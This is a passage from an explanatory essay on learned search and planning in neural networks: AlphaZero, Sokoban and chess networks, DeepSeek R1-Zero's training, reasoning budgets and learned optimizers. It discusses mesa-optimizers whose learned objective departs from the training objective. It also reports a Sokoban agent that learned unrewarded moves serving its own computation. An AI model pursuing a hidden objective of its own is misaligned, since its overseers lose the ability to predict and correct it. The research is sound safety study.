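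| Move | Q | P | n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.65 | 80 | 0.55 + 6.5/81 = 0.63 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.34 | 19 | 0.50 + 3.4/20 = 0.67 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 + 0.1/2 = 0.55 |

The program simulates B next, although A has the better average. UCT, the older rule, doesn't use a network's probabilities and would pick C, which has been tried only once.

After the search, training adjusts the network's probability for each move to be closer to the share of simulations that move got. The network gradually learns to predict the search's results, which makes the next search better.

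AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and didn't lose any of its 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional engine that examined 70 million. The match doesn't isolate the benefit of selective search, because the two programs also judged positions differently and ran on different hardware. People search even more selectively. Callaway and colleagues mention that Garry Kasparov evaluated about three positions a second in his narrow loss to Deep Blue, which evaluated 200 million.

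People wrote AlphaZero's selection rule as a heuristic, and training never changes it. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) later showed that the rule approximately finds the mix of moves that maximizes value minus a penalty for departing from the network's probabilities.

### Training the search itself

In *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, Hamrick and colleagues (2017) trained a "metacontroller" to control the search. It learns by reinforcement which computations to run and how many, and it can call on several trained "experts", some of which use a model of the environment. The metacontroller addresses the metalevel decision problem of Hay and colleagues with a network instead of a hand-made policy.

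Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning model-based planning from scratch*, built a planner that can imagine a varying number of actions before taking each real one. It can try several alternatives for the same step, chain actions together, or return to an earlier imagined state and branch off from there. Its training rewards success and subtracts a penalty for computation, so it learns when imagining more isn't worthwhile. It has much more internal agency than a network with a halting head. The number of options also grows as it works, because it can continue from any state it has imagined.

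In *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (2018), the network keeps the basic structure of Monte Carlo tree search, including a tree-structured memory, but learns how to run the simulations and grow the tree. Researchers have also trained language models on written records of searches, including dead ends, so that they write out their own searches before answering.

### A game player with no planner built in

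All of these designs have a place for search. The more surprising evidence comes from networks whose designers didn't include one.

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small maze onto target squares. The player can't pull, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the game by reinforcement learning. They gave it no model of the rules and no search procedure. The network's main version has three layers, which it runs three times before each move.

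After a billion steps of practice, this network solved 99% of the test levels. Three networks with planning procedures built into their structure solved 84%, 57% and 56%. A large ordinary network without recurrence eventually reached 96% but learned much more slowly. After 20 million steps it solved 14%, while the recurrent network solved 80%.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior. They argued that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from little data and do better with more time to compute, and their network did all three. A skeptic could still argue that the network had learned a very large set of rules of thumb.

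### Finding the plans and changing them

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design. They used probes, which are simple formulas trained to extract a particular fact from the numbers a network computes. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These predictions form a plan when drawn as arrows on the board. The probes did far better than similar formulas given only the board, which suggests that the network, rather than the probes, had worked out the plan.

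The network extended several plans at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and changed them when a route turned out to be blocked. The plans also kept improving when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps.

Bush and colleagues then showed that the network's behavior depends on these plans by editing them. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the network's numbers to mean "never goes here" along the short route and to point toward the long one. With edits to the last layer, the player took the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random edits of similar size. In levels where the choice was about a box's route, the edits worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random edits.

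*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found similar plans on standard hard levels, where a probe could predict box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the plans was less reliable there, changing a box's direction as intended about half the time.

They also noticed that the player sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step subtracts 0.1 from its reward. Several experiments suggest that the circles give the network time to compute:

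- The plan grew by about 2.0 squares per step during circles and 1.4 at comparable moments outside them.
- When the researchers made the player stand still for six steps first, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared.
- They trained new versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These replaced many of the circles with standing still.

Training had produced moves that mainly benefited the network's own computation. Nobody had rewarded these moves directly, but finishing a level earns 10 points, so a better plan is worth losing a few tenths of a point. This is a very small example of what worried Tallinn and Bostrom, in a system that was already an agent within its game. A tool that can't act has no such moves, although it might be able to delay its answer.

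It is less clear that the network searches. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and selecting the best one. In 2024 they found no sign that the network stored a value for each competing plan, and concluded, with low confidence, that it didn't search in this sense. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then traced the mechanism through the network's weights. It works roughly like this:

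1. Some weights start short pieces of path at the boxes and targets.
2. Others extend each piece a square at a time, preferably in a straight line.
3. Obstacles add negative values, which spread back along a piece and erase it, so that another route can take over.
4. Where two pieces point in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

When the researchers cut the connections responsible for the last step in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. They also used their explanation to improve the network, which had trained only on 10×10 boards. After they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40×40 level.

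The network generates candidates and compares them, but it compares pieces of paths and doesn't score whole plans. I. J. Good or Russell would hardly count this as choosing computations by their value, because the network extends and prunes paths everywhere on the board at once, using the same weights at every step. The circles come closer to that, because the network's output affects how much it computes before an irreversible push.

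### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero. They removed its tree search and kept only the network that proposes moves in a single pass. This network is a transformer that treats each board square as a token.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker one didn't, since these probably require looking ahead. In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player makes a second move. If the network looks ahead, the square where the second move will land should already affect its choice of the first.

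The researchers replaced the network's numbers for that one square with numbers from a slightly altered position. On average, this did as much damage as reducing the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. They also found an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, that often carries information from the second move's square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights to zero did at least as much damage as a drop from 50% to 18%. A probe could read the second move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a network with random weights.

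Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it does, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

Even a correct look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move Leela's network would have played after each layer. The researchers collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move and the final layer replaced it. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the solution usually involved a sacrifice, and the late layers favored safer play. When the researchers adjusted its numbers to counter that preference,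 the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

### Storing the results of search

A developer can also run the search during training and store its results in a network's weights, so that the network needs little or no search at run time. This is called amortization. AlphaZero's training does this partially, since the network learns to predict the outcome of its own search.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict how the chess engine Stockfish evaluates moves. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15 billion evaluations, which would take one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. To play, the program scores each legal move once and picks the one with the highest score.

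The largest network, with 270 million weights, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. Memorizing positions can't explain this because nearly every game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data.

The table compares it with other programs in an engine tournament. The tournament ratings aren't on the same scale as the online rating. On this kind of scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%.

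| Program | Search during play | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero's value network | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela's value network | None | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used to make the training data | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

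Search still adds a great deal. With 400 simulations, Leela is rated 440 points higher than its value network alone, which corresponds to a score of about 93% against that network. Ruoss and colleagues' network had trouble finishing won games. When several moves all looked certain to win, it might start one plan and switch to another on the next move, because it had no record of what it had been doing. The researchers fixed this by consulting Stockfish in such positions, so the program still used some search.

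A network without search code may still search. Jenner and colleagues suggest that Ruoss and colleagues' network, which resembles Leela's in design and strength, may also have learned to look ahead. In tests on smaller networks of equal size, those with eight or more layers solved about 80% of the puzzles, while those with two or four layers solved between 41% and 55%. The deeper networks may have done better because they had room for several steps of calculation, but the difference could have other causes.

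Amortization is a serious challenge to the argument's fourth premise, that competition selects systems that choose their own computations. A company that has to answer millions of similar questions may do best to run the search once, to train a network, and then sell that network, which does the same amount of computation for every question. This is less attractive when questions are unusual or when nobody has a good search program for the network to learn from. In the chess results, the strongest programs combined a trained network with search.

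### Planning inside language models

There is less evidence about language models. Jenner and colleagues cite work by Pal and colleagues, who could partly read a model's later tokens from the numbers it had computed at earlier ones but didn't focus on whether this information affects what the model writes next. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku identifies possible rhymes before it begins a line of rhyming verse. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations apply only to the prompts the researchers examined, whereas their own account of the Sokoban network's weights applies to every level.

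Choosing a rhyme in advance is planning, but it is much narrower than a general search procedure. When language models search at length, they mostly do it in writing, where people can at least read the steps.

### What a learned search aims at

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when training produces a network that is itself an optimizer. The training algorithm, called the base optimizer, searches for weights that score well. If the resulting network also searches for whatever does best on some objective, it is a mesa-optimizer. An ordinary image classifier isn't one, because training optimizes its weights but the classifier only computes a label.

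A mesa-optimizer's objective can differ from the one used in training, because training rewards only results. Suppose engineers train a network to find the shortest route across a town, and in every training town the shortest route is also the flattest. A network that searches for the flattest route would get a perfect score. In a town where the two routes differ, it would search just as well but return the flattest route instead of the shortest. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of getting the two objectives to match inner alignment.

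Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) argue that the Sokoban network proves mesa-optimizers exist. It has an internal planning process, and the strength of its path signals works somewhat like an estimate of value. This estimate ignores the length of a path, whereas the training reward falls with every step. The network tends to take short routes only because a short path connects a box to its target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. They consider the difference benign, which seems right, since the player still tries to get every box onto a target.

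It is debatable whether this counts as having an objective of its own. The network's preference for short routes comes from the way it extends paths, and a critic could call the network a path-finding device with some quirks. The chess results complicate the question further, because in 97% of the puzzles where Leela's network dropped the right move, its estimate of the outcome still favored that move over the one it played. It played the wrong move because its habit of playing safe had overridden its calculation, not because it was skillfully pursuing a different goal. Other trained networks may well be similar mixtures of search and habit.

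In other experiments, trained networks competently pursued goals their designers didn't intend, but researchers mostly judged the networks by their behavior and didn't identify a search inside them. In the Sokoban work, researchers did find a search, but the only difference in objective they found was harmless. Neither line of work shows a learned search directed at something dangerous, and Taufeeque and colleagues say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize any goal.

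Learned search poses a more immediate problem for the safety of tools because it has no written objective to check. Anyone can read the formula that System R minimizes, but several teams needed years to work out what the Sokoban network does, and that network has only 1.29 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a current language model.

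## Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning as a test

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Each new token depends on everything the model has written so far, so the text it writes affects what it computes later. The model can check a result, abandon a method or start again. It has many more options than a query planner or a halting head, because its next step can be anything it can express in words or symbols.

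Developers built these models years after Yudkowsky and Branwen made their case, which makes them a fair test of it. If the argument is right, a model rewarded only for correct answers should learn to control its own reasoning, and doing so should improve its answers. Branwen also treats choosing a computation and choosing an action as the same kind of problem, which suggests that the habit of controlling its reasoning should carry over to the model's actions.

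### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

OpenAI released the first of these models, o1, in September 2024. A few months later, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described two reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The one called R1-Zero is the better test, because it had no worked examples of reasoning to imitate. It started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text from web pages and e-books. The reinforcement learning then repeated these steps thousands of times:

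1. The model receives a question with a checkable answer, and an instruction to write its reasoning first and its answer afterwards. The instruction doesn't mention checking or trying several methods.
2. It writes a group of separate attempts at the same question.
3. A program scores each attempt by fixed rules. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. The model also gets a reward for using the required format.
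4. The program compares each score r with the rest of the group by calculating A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation).
5. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more probable if A is positive and less probable if it is negative.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. This method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

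DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score R1-Zero's answers because R1-Zero might have learned to exploit the network's mistakes. No rule rewarded any particular way of reasoning, and every token of a successful attempt got the same credit, whether it had helped or not.

### Better answers and longer reasoning

The best-known result comes from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students. R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, according to the first version of the paper. The later version, published in *Nature*, gives a final accuracy of 77.9%. Human contestants averaged 37.8%.

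R1-Zero's reasoning also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model began to revisit earlier steps and try other approaches. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, reports that words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" came to appear five to seven times as often as at the start. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and became common only after about step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and both the length and the score jumped. The higher limit may therefore partly explain the increased use of "wait".

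DeepSeek's main model, R1, went through similar training but also learned from selected examples. It used fewer than 100 tokens on a question like 1 + 1, under 7,000 on the simpler problems from recent mathematics contests, and over 18,000 on the hardest. It solved 61.8% of these contest problems with an average of 8,793 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Running GPT-4o 16 times on each problem and taking the most common answer hardly helped, though the 16 attempts together took more tokens than R1. Later steps in R1's reasoning can build on earlier ones, whereas GPT-4o's attempts were independent. The two models differ in many other ways, so R1-Zero's improvement over its own starting point is stronger evidence.

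R1 doesn't control its reasoning perfectly. It sometimes gets stuck on a wrong line of reasoning, and a fixed rule imposed from outside, taking the most common of 64 answers, raised its AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%.

R1-Zero's rewards also didn't account for the resources that computation uses, which is half of the theory of metareasoning. Extra tokens carried no penalty until the model reached the length limit, so it could learn how to use more computation but had little reason to learn when to stop. Guo and colleagues report that R1 still reasons too long on simple questions.

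### Disputes about the cause

The growth in length may partly have been an accident of the training formula. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that the original version of GRPO divides each attempt's effect on training by its number of tokens. If one wrong attempt has 1,000 tokens and another has 4,000, each token of the longer one gets a quarter of the penalty, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among right answers, the division favors short ones. Liu and colleagues removed this division and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Their model's wrong answers stopped getting longer and longer, and it reasoned about as well as a model trained with the original formula.

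*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports a similar effect in a simpler training method, which produced longer answers when it learned from both right and wrong attempts than when it learned only from right ones. But *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect in GRPO is not very significant, because the contributions of right and wrong attempts roughly balance within each training step. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a related method.

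It isn't clear that the formula affected R1-Zero, because the version printed in DeepSeek's paper doesn't divide by length. The paper's supplement describes another influence on length. An older method, PPO, subtracts a penalty at every token for departing from an earlier version of the model, which may discourage long answers. GRPO applies this penalty differently. Length therefore depends on details unrelated to how useful the reasoning is, so longer reasoning alone is weak evidence that a model has learned to control its reasoning.

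A second objection is that the base model already had these skills before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained. It wrote things like "wait" and "let's check", and it sometimes corrected itself. R1-Zero did this more often, but its attempts with more self-correction weren't necessarily more accurate. The checking may still have been useful, since a model may check more when a problem is hard.

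DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's training text included many answers written by OpenAI's models, as well as a great deal of mathematical reasoning. To answer the suspicion that R1-Zero had only copied o1, the researchers trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released the month before o1. It scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The *Nature* supplement reports a similar gap on the 2025 contest, 18.1% against 4.6%. The trained model's skills cannot have been copied from o1, but they may have come from other text.

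Other evidence suggests that they often did. When Liu and colleagues let several base models try each problem eight times, every model found some right answers. Reinforcement learning depends on this, because it has nothing to reward if a model never succeeds. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) cites an analysis by Yue and colleagues, which found that this training makes a model more likely to succeed within a few tries, but that the base model's abilities still limit what it can solve with many tries.

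Training R1-Zero for correct answers evidently made it use its skills more, and for the argument about tools, this matters more than where the skills came from. The first two predictions are right in this limited sense, but using more computation is only part of controlling it.

### An exam with a shared budget

A good controller also has to decide where computation will help most. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested this by giving models exams with 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each model received all the questions and their point values at once. The researchers told it that it had a single budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam, told it the size of that budget, and asked it to maximize its score. It could answer in any order, skip questions or return to them. After the budget ran out, the researchers asked for its final answers and did not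 count those tokens against the budget.

They tested two small models trained on R1's output, three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. For each exam length they built 50 exams and reused them with different question orders and point values. To estimate the effort a model put into a question, they counted the tokens between its mentions of that question's number and the next. This estimate is approximate because a model can mention a question without working on it.

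The models mostly worked through the questions in the order presented. The correlation between a question's position and when a model worked on it was 0.68, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The table shows how three properties of a question were related to the number of tokens it got. It also shows how the models' scores compared with those from an equal split, in which each question had its own prompt and an equal share of the budget.

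| Questions | Tokens and position | Tokens and difficulty | Tokens and point value | Score compared with equal split | Models that beat the equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | 0.33 | 0.00 | +2.6 points | 4 of 7 |
| 10 | −0.38 | 0.26 | 0.04 | −0.4 points | 3 of 7 |
| 20 | −0.48 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −5.0 points | 0 of 7 |

The models used fewer tokens on later questions, especially in long exams, and a question's point value had little effect. They used more tokens on harder questions when the token budget was generous, but less consistently as the budget tightened. Fan and colleagues interpret this as the models reacting to difficulty rather than planning, because a model keeps going once it is in the middle of a hard question. On exams with 20 questions, the five smaller models did substantial work on only 8.1 questions on average, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on only 4.7.

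To check whether the models at least picked good questions, the researchers had each model attempt every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens. They scored each question as its points divided by the tokens the model had used, or zero if the answer was wrong. An ideal test-taker would begin with the highest-scoring questions. In one set of ten-question exams, the models' selections matched this ideal no better than a random choice would. The models used about a third of their reasoning tokens on questions they had failed even with the large budget.

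Telling the models to plan how they would use the budget helped them reach more questions. With 20 questions, the smaller models did substantial work on 54% of them instead of 40%. But the order of work barely changed, and point values mattered no more than before. In another test, the easiest questions were worth the most. The two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower when the hardest questions came first than when the easiest came first. Most of the smaller models lost little or nothing, and the largest Qwen3 tended to work on later questions first. So some models have some ability to reorder their work, but it didn't lead to better choices in general. In a test on predicting the output of short programs, four of the models followed the given order almost exactly.

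The five-point gap between the models and an equal split may not be entirely due to poor budgeting, because separate prompts also prevent one question from distracting the model from another. On the short exams, concentrating on a few questions sometimes helped. The study also didn't include the strongest closed models. Even so, the result counts against the view that a system should choose its own computations, because an equal split, which ignores everything about the questions, beat all seven models on the longest exam.

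These models' training may explain the result. R1-Zero's training scored each question separately, and using tokens on one question did not reduce the number available for others. A model trained this way can learn to work hard on each question without learning to give up on any. It has considerable internal agency within a question but little across questions.

### Training models to ration their reasoning

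Researchers have tried to teach this directly by charging for tokens. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based a reward on the value of computation. For a question x with the right answer y, a piece of written reasoning z earns

log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − γ × (number of tokens in z).

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability the model gives to the right answer, and γ is the penalty per token. Suppose γ is 0.01 and the reasoning takes 100 tokens. If the reasoning raises the probability from 10% to 80%, the reward is 2.08 − 1 = 1.08. If it raises the probability from 80% to 95%, the reward is 0.17 − 1 = −0.83, and the model would have done better to answer without reasoning.

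In each round of training, the model wrote four pieces of reasoning per question, and the researchers kept those that scored above the question's average as training examples. They compared this with STaR, an earlier method that keeps any reasoning that leads to a right answer. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, average accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 61.9% for STaR, and the average reasoning shrank from 215 tokens to 146. The smaller model also became more accurate with fewer tokens. Both models cut their reasoning more on questions they could already answer without it, so they hadn't just learned to write less everywhere. However, the tasks were short, such as school science questions and simple word problems, whereas R1 often reasons for thousands of tokens.

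Kassenaar and colleagues worked with a small model trained on R1's output. They had it begin every response by choosing one of three modes: answer almost immediately, reason briefly, or reason at length. A correct answer in either of the two shorter modes started with a higher reward, which fell with every token. The immediate mode gave the highest reward for responses up to about 800 tokens, the brief mode up to about 3,000, and the long mode beyond that.

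Their first attempt, with only two modes, failed. The task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Within 50 training steps the model always picked the same mode, and the labels had become meaningless because its "short" reasoning was as long as its "long" reasoning. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens, and more tokens didn't help with the problems the model couldn't solve. The argument's first premise, that computations differ in value, hardly applied to the choice between these modes, so the model had nothing useful to learn.

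On competition mathematics, where problems vary more, three modes worked. The researchers still had to force the model to try each mode at first, correct for modes it overused, and mark an answer wrong if it exceeded its mode's token limit. Without such limits, the reward had not kept the modes distinct. The trained model used the immediate mode mostly on easy problems and the long mode mostly on hard ones. Its average response fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, and its accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%.

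Much of that saving could have come from reasoning less on every problem, so Kassenaar and colleagues also trained versions that always used the same mode. These would have needed 27% more tokens to match the accuracy of the version that chose its mode. The advantage of choosing was larger on easier school problems and disappeared on AIME problems, nearly all of which need long reasoning. As the theory predicts, choosing saves the most when questions differ in ways the system can recognize. In this experiment, it made the model more efficient but no more accurate than before.

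Such a choice can be as simple as picking one token. In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) train only the first token, which determines whether the model reasons at all. This takes about 2% of the computation that earlier methods needed for training. Even before this training, a fixed threshold on the model's own probabilities could select 155 of 500 mathematics problems to answer without reasoning, with overall accuracy falling from 83.6% to 82.2%. Some commercial products now let the model set its own thinking time, but a single such decision involves far less internal agency than planning a long task.

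None of these methods trains a model to take an exam like the one in Fan and colleagues' paper. ROI-Reasoning, a newer method they mention, trains models to solve or skip questions under a shared limit, but the model still has to take the questions in a fixed order. A designer who wants good budgeting today could also use an ordinary program to allocate tokens and control when each attempt stops.

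### From reasoning to action

R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators, and its only output was text. In that respect it was a pure tool AI in Karnofsky's sense. Its developers, Guo and colleagues, saw the lack of tool use as a shortcoming. They wrote that training a model to use tools would not be hard, and they expected the next version to use them. They also imagined systems that would test their own answers in the real world with chemical or biological reagents.

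Adding tool use to written reasoning is a small technical step. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software runs the search or program and adds the result to the text the model is reading. The model then continues its reasoning. By 2023, researchers were already having language models alternate between reasoning, actions and the results of those actions. Reinforcement learning can train this whole sequence in the same way as written reasoning, with a reward if the task ends well. The training algorithm treats both "check the sum again" and a request to a calculator as tokens that make success more or less likely.

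But the skill didn't automatically carry over. R1 scored twice as high on the 2024 AIME as DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base, with 79.8% against 39.2%. The gap was much smaller on a benchmark of real software problems, where R1 solved 49.2% and V3 solved 42.0%. DeepSeek explained that it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing each attempt took too long. Models became better at acting largely because developers gave them tools and then trained them on tasks that required action. The third prediction therefore describes what developers did better than it describes what R1-Zero's training produced by itself.

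A model that acts must also decide when to think before its next action, which is a new version of the metareasoning problem. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should Agents Think?* that one piece of reasoning often supports several later actions. They took records of successful tasks and removed the reasoning before one action at a time. If the model still gave nearly the same probability to that action and all the later ones, they left the reasoning out. They trained a model with 9 billion weights on the shortened records, then trained it further with reinforcement learning that discouraged unnecessary reasoning.

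Compared with ordinary training of the same kind, this cut reasoning tokens by 32% in simulated science experiments, 80% in online shopping, 46% in tasks with everyday apps and 62% in information searches. Success rates stayed about the same or improved. A plan made at one step can evidently guide a model through several more, which is a modest form of planning ahead. As in the other studies, the researchers had to add the pressure to think less.

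Models can now also act for much longer. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. On METR's mostly software-related tasks, this length has been doubling every several months.

Models probably couldn't finish longer and longer tasks without deciding fairly well what to do next. The exam results need not contradict this, because the exams tested a different skill. METR measures whether a model completes one task, during which it can run code and learn from errors. Fan and colleagues measured how a model divides a tight budget among unrelated questions, with no feedback on whether its answers are right. A model could be very good at completing single tasks and still waste a lot of computation.

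### Scoring the forecasts

When Ben West asked in 2023 whether Karnofsky or his critics had forecast better, the best-known AI systems were chatbots that wrote text for people to use as they chose. West listed what each side had predicted but didn't say which had done better. One reader credited Karnofsky with anticipating such systems so early, but thought Branwen's prediction was proving more accurate because developers were already turning chatbots into agents as fast as they could.

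The three years since then have strengthened that judgment. Karnofsky claimed that a very capable tool was possible, and R1 supports this, since it solved hard problems without any means of acting. His other claim, that people should expect advanced AI to take this form by default, has held up poorly. Developers came to treat the lack of tools as a defect to fix in the next version, and the capable models that METR tests work as agents. Whether an AI is a tool or an agent also now depends less on the model than on the software around it, because the same model can answer questions in one product and operate a computer in another.

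Events have so far favored Branwen's economic claim that agents would beat tools because people want the job done. The evidence for the claim about intelligence is more mixed. Reinforcement learning on whole lines of reasoning did produce much better answers, as Branwen expected. But DeepSeek-V3-Base first learned from a huge collection of text that engineers had chosen, and its later training depended on what it had learned there. This fits Branwen's warning against using reinforcement learning from scratch, but it fits less well with the idea that a system becomes intelligent mainly by choosing what to learn from. The exam results also show that a model can reason very well while choosing poorly among its questions.

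Yudkowsky's objection that a planner can't examine every option has held up. Reasoning models don't come close to trying every possible line of reasoning, and their answers depend heavily on which ones they write. The older claim, that a machine needs goals to decide how to think, is harder to judge. The goal of R1-Zero's training was to get right answers in the required format, but the finished model chooses its next step with fixed weights. The results described here don't show whether its habits come from something like a goal or from a large collection of rules about what usually helps.

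## Systems that change their own training

People at DeepSeek picked the questions R1-Zero trained on, wrote the formula for its updates and set the maximum length of its attempts. Software can take over choices like these, and Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* predicts it will. Branwen sees no difference in principle between a network's weights and the settings engineers fix by hand, except that the settings are harder to learn.

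Branwen imagines an online service in which a large network designs smaller ones for customers. A customer uploads examples and says how much mistakes cost. The large network then tries out designs, trading accuracy against the price of computing and reusing what it learned from thousands of earlier customers. Google and Facebook already ran services that tuned some settings this way.

The phrase "self-improving AI" can refer to three quite different arrangements:

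- A person runs an optimizer on a model.
- One model improves another.
- A model chooses changes to itself.

Only a model that chooses changes to itself has control over its own computation, and examples of this are still rare.

### Learning how to update weights

Engineers usually train a network with a formula. For each weight, the program calculates a gradient, which measures how quickly the error would rise if the weight increased. It then moves the weight the other way:

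new weight = old weight − α × gradient,

where α is the learning rate. If the weight is 2.0, the gradient 0.5 and α 0.1, the new weight is 1.95. Popular formulas such as Adam also adapt the step to each weight's recent gradients, but people wrote those rules too.

A learned optimizer is a network that outputs the weight updates of another network. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the formula with

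θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + m(gₜ, hₜ; φ).

Here θ is a weight, g is its gradient, h is the optimizer's memory of earlier gradients, and φ is the optimizer's weights. The optimizer can learn to take a bigger step when a gradient has pointed the same way for ten steps. To find a good φ, the researchers had the optimizer train small networks and adjusted φ to reduce the networks' total error over training. The optimizer handles each weight separately, so it can train networks of different sizes.

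The learned optimizer beat Adam and other standard formulas on problems like those it was trained on. It also worked on a network with twice as many units, or a second layer. But it failed when the researchers changed the activation function (the simple formula that each unit applies to its input), a change Adam handles easily.

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this in *VeLO* by scaling up training. They trained their optimizer on a huge variety of small tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months of computing (a TPU is Google's AI chip). On 83 test tasks, VeLO needed no tuning, and on about half of them it was more than four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate. It did poorly on networks with more than about 500 million weights, on runs longer than about 200,000 steps, and on reinforcement learning. Those limits exclude most of the training that AI companies spend money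 on.

An independent test was less favorable even on ordinary tasks. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues ran VeLO on a standard industry benchmark and found that it did need tuning for each problem and reduced the error no faster than its competitors.

### Searching for network designs

Zoph and Le (2016) applied reinforcement learning to the design of networks in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. Their method repeats four steps:

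1. A recurrent network, the controller, writes a description of a new network as a series of choices, such as the size and number of filters in each layer.
2. A program builds that network and trains it.
3. The program measures the network's accuracy on images it did not train on. This is the controller's reward.
4. Training makes the controller's choices more probable if the reward was higher than the recent average, and less probable if it was lower.

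The controller tried 12,800 designs for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The best had an error rate of 3.65%, 0.09 percentage points lower than an earlier network of a similar type that people had designed. The search used hundreds of processors to get this small improvement.

It also wasn't clear that the controller's learning had helped. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared several search methods with random choice. They picked designs at random, stopped training the unpromising ones early, and ended up with designs that did at least as well as those from ENAS, a leading search method, on both an image benchmark and a text benchmark. A second version, in which all the random designs shared one set of weights, beat the published search methods on text and came close to the best of them on images. Many of the papers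 they examined also left out code or settings needed to repeat the results exactly.

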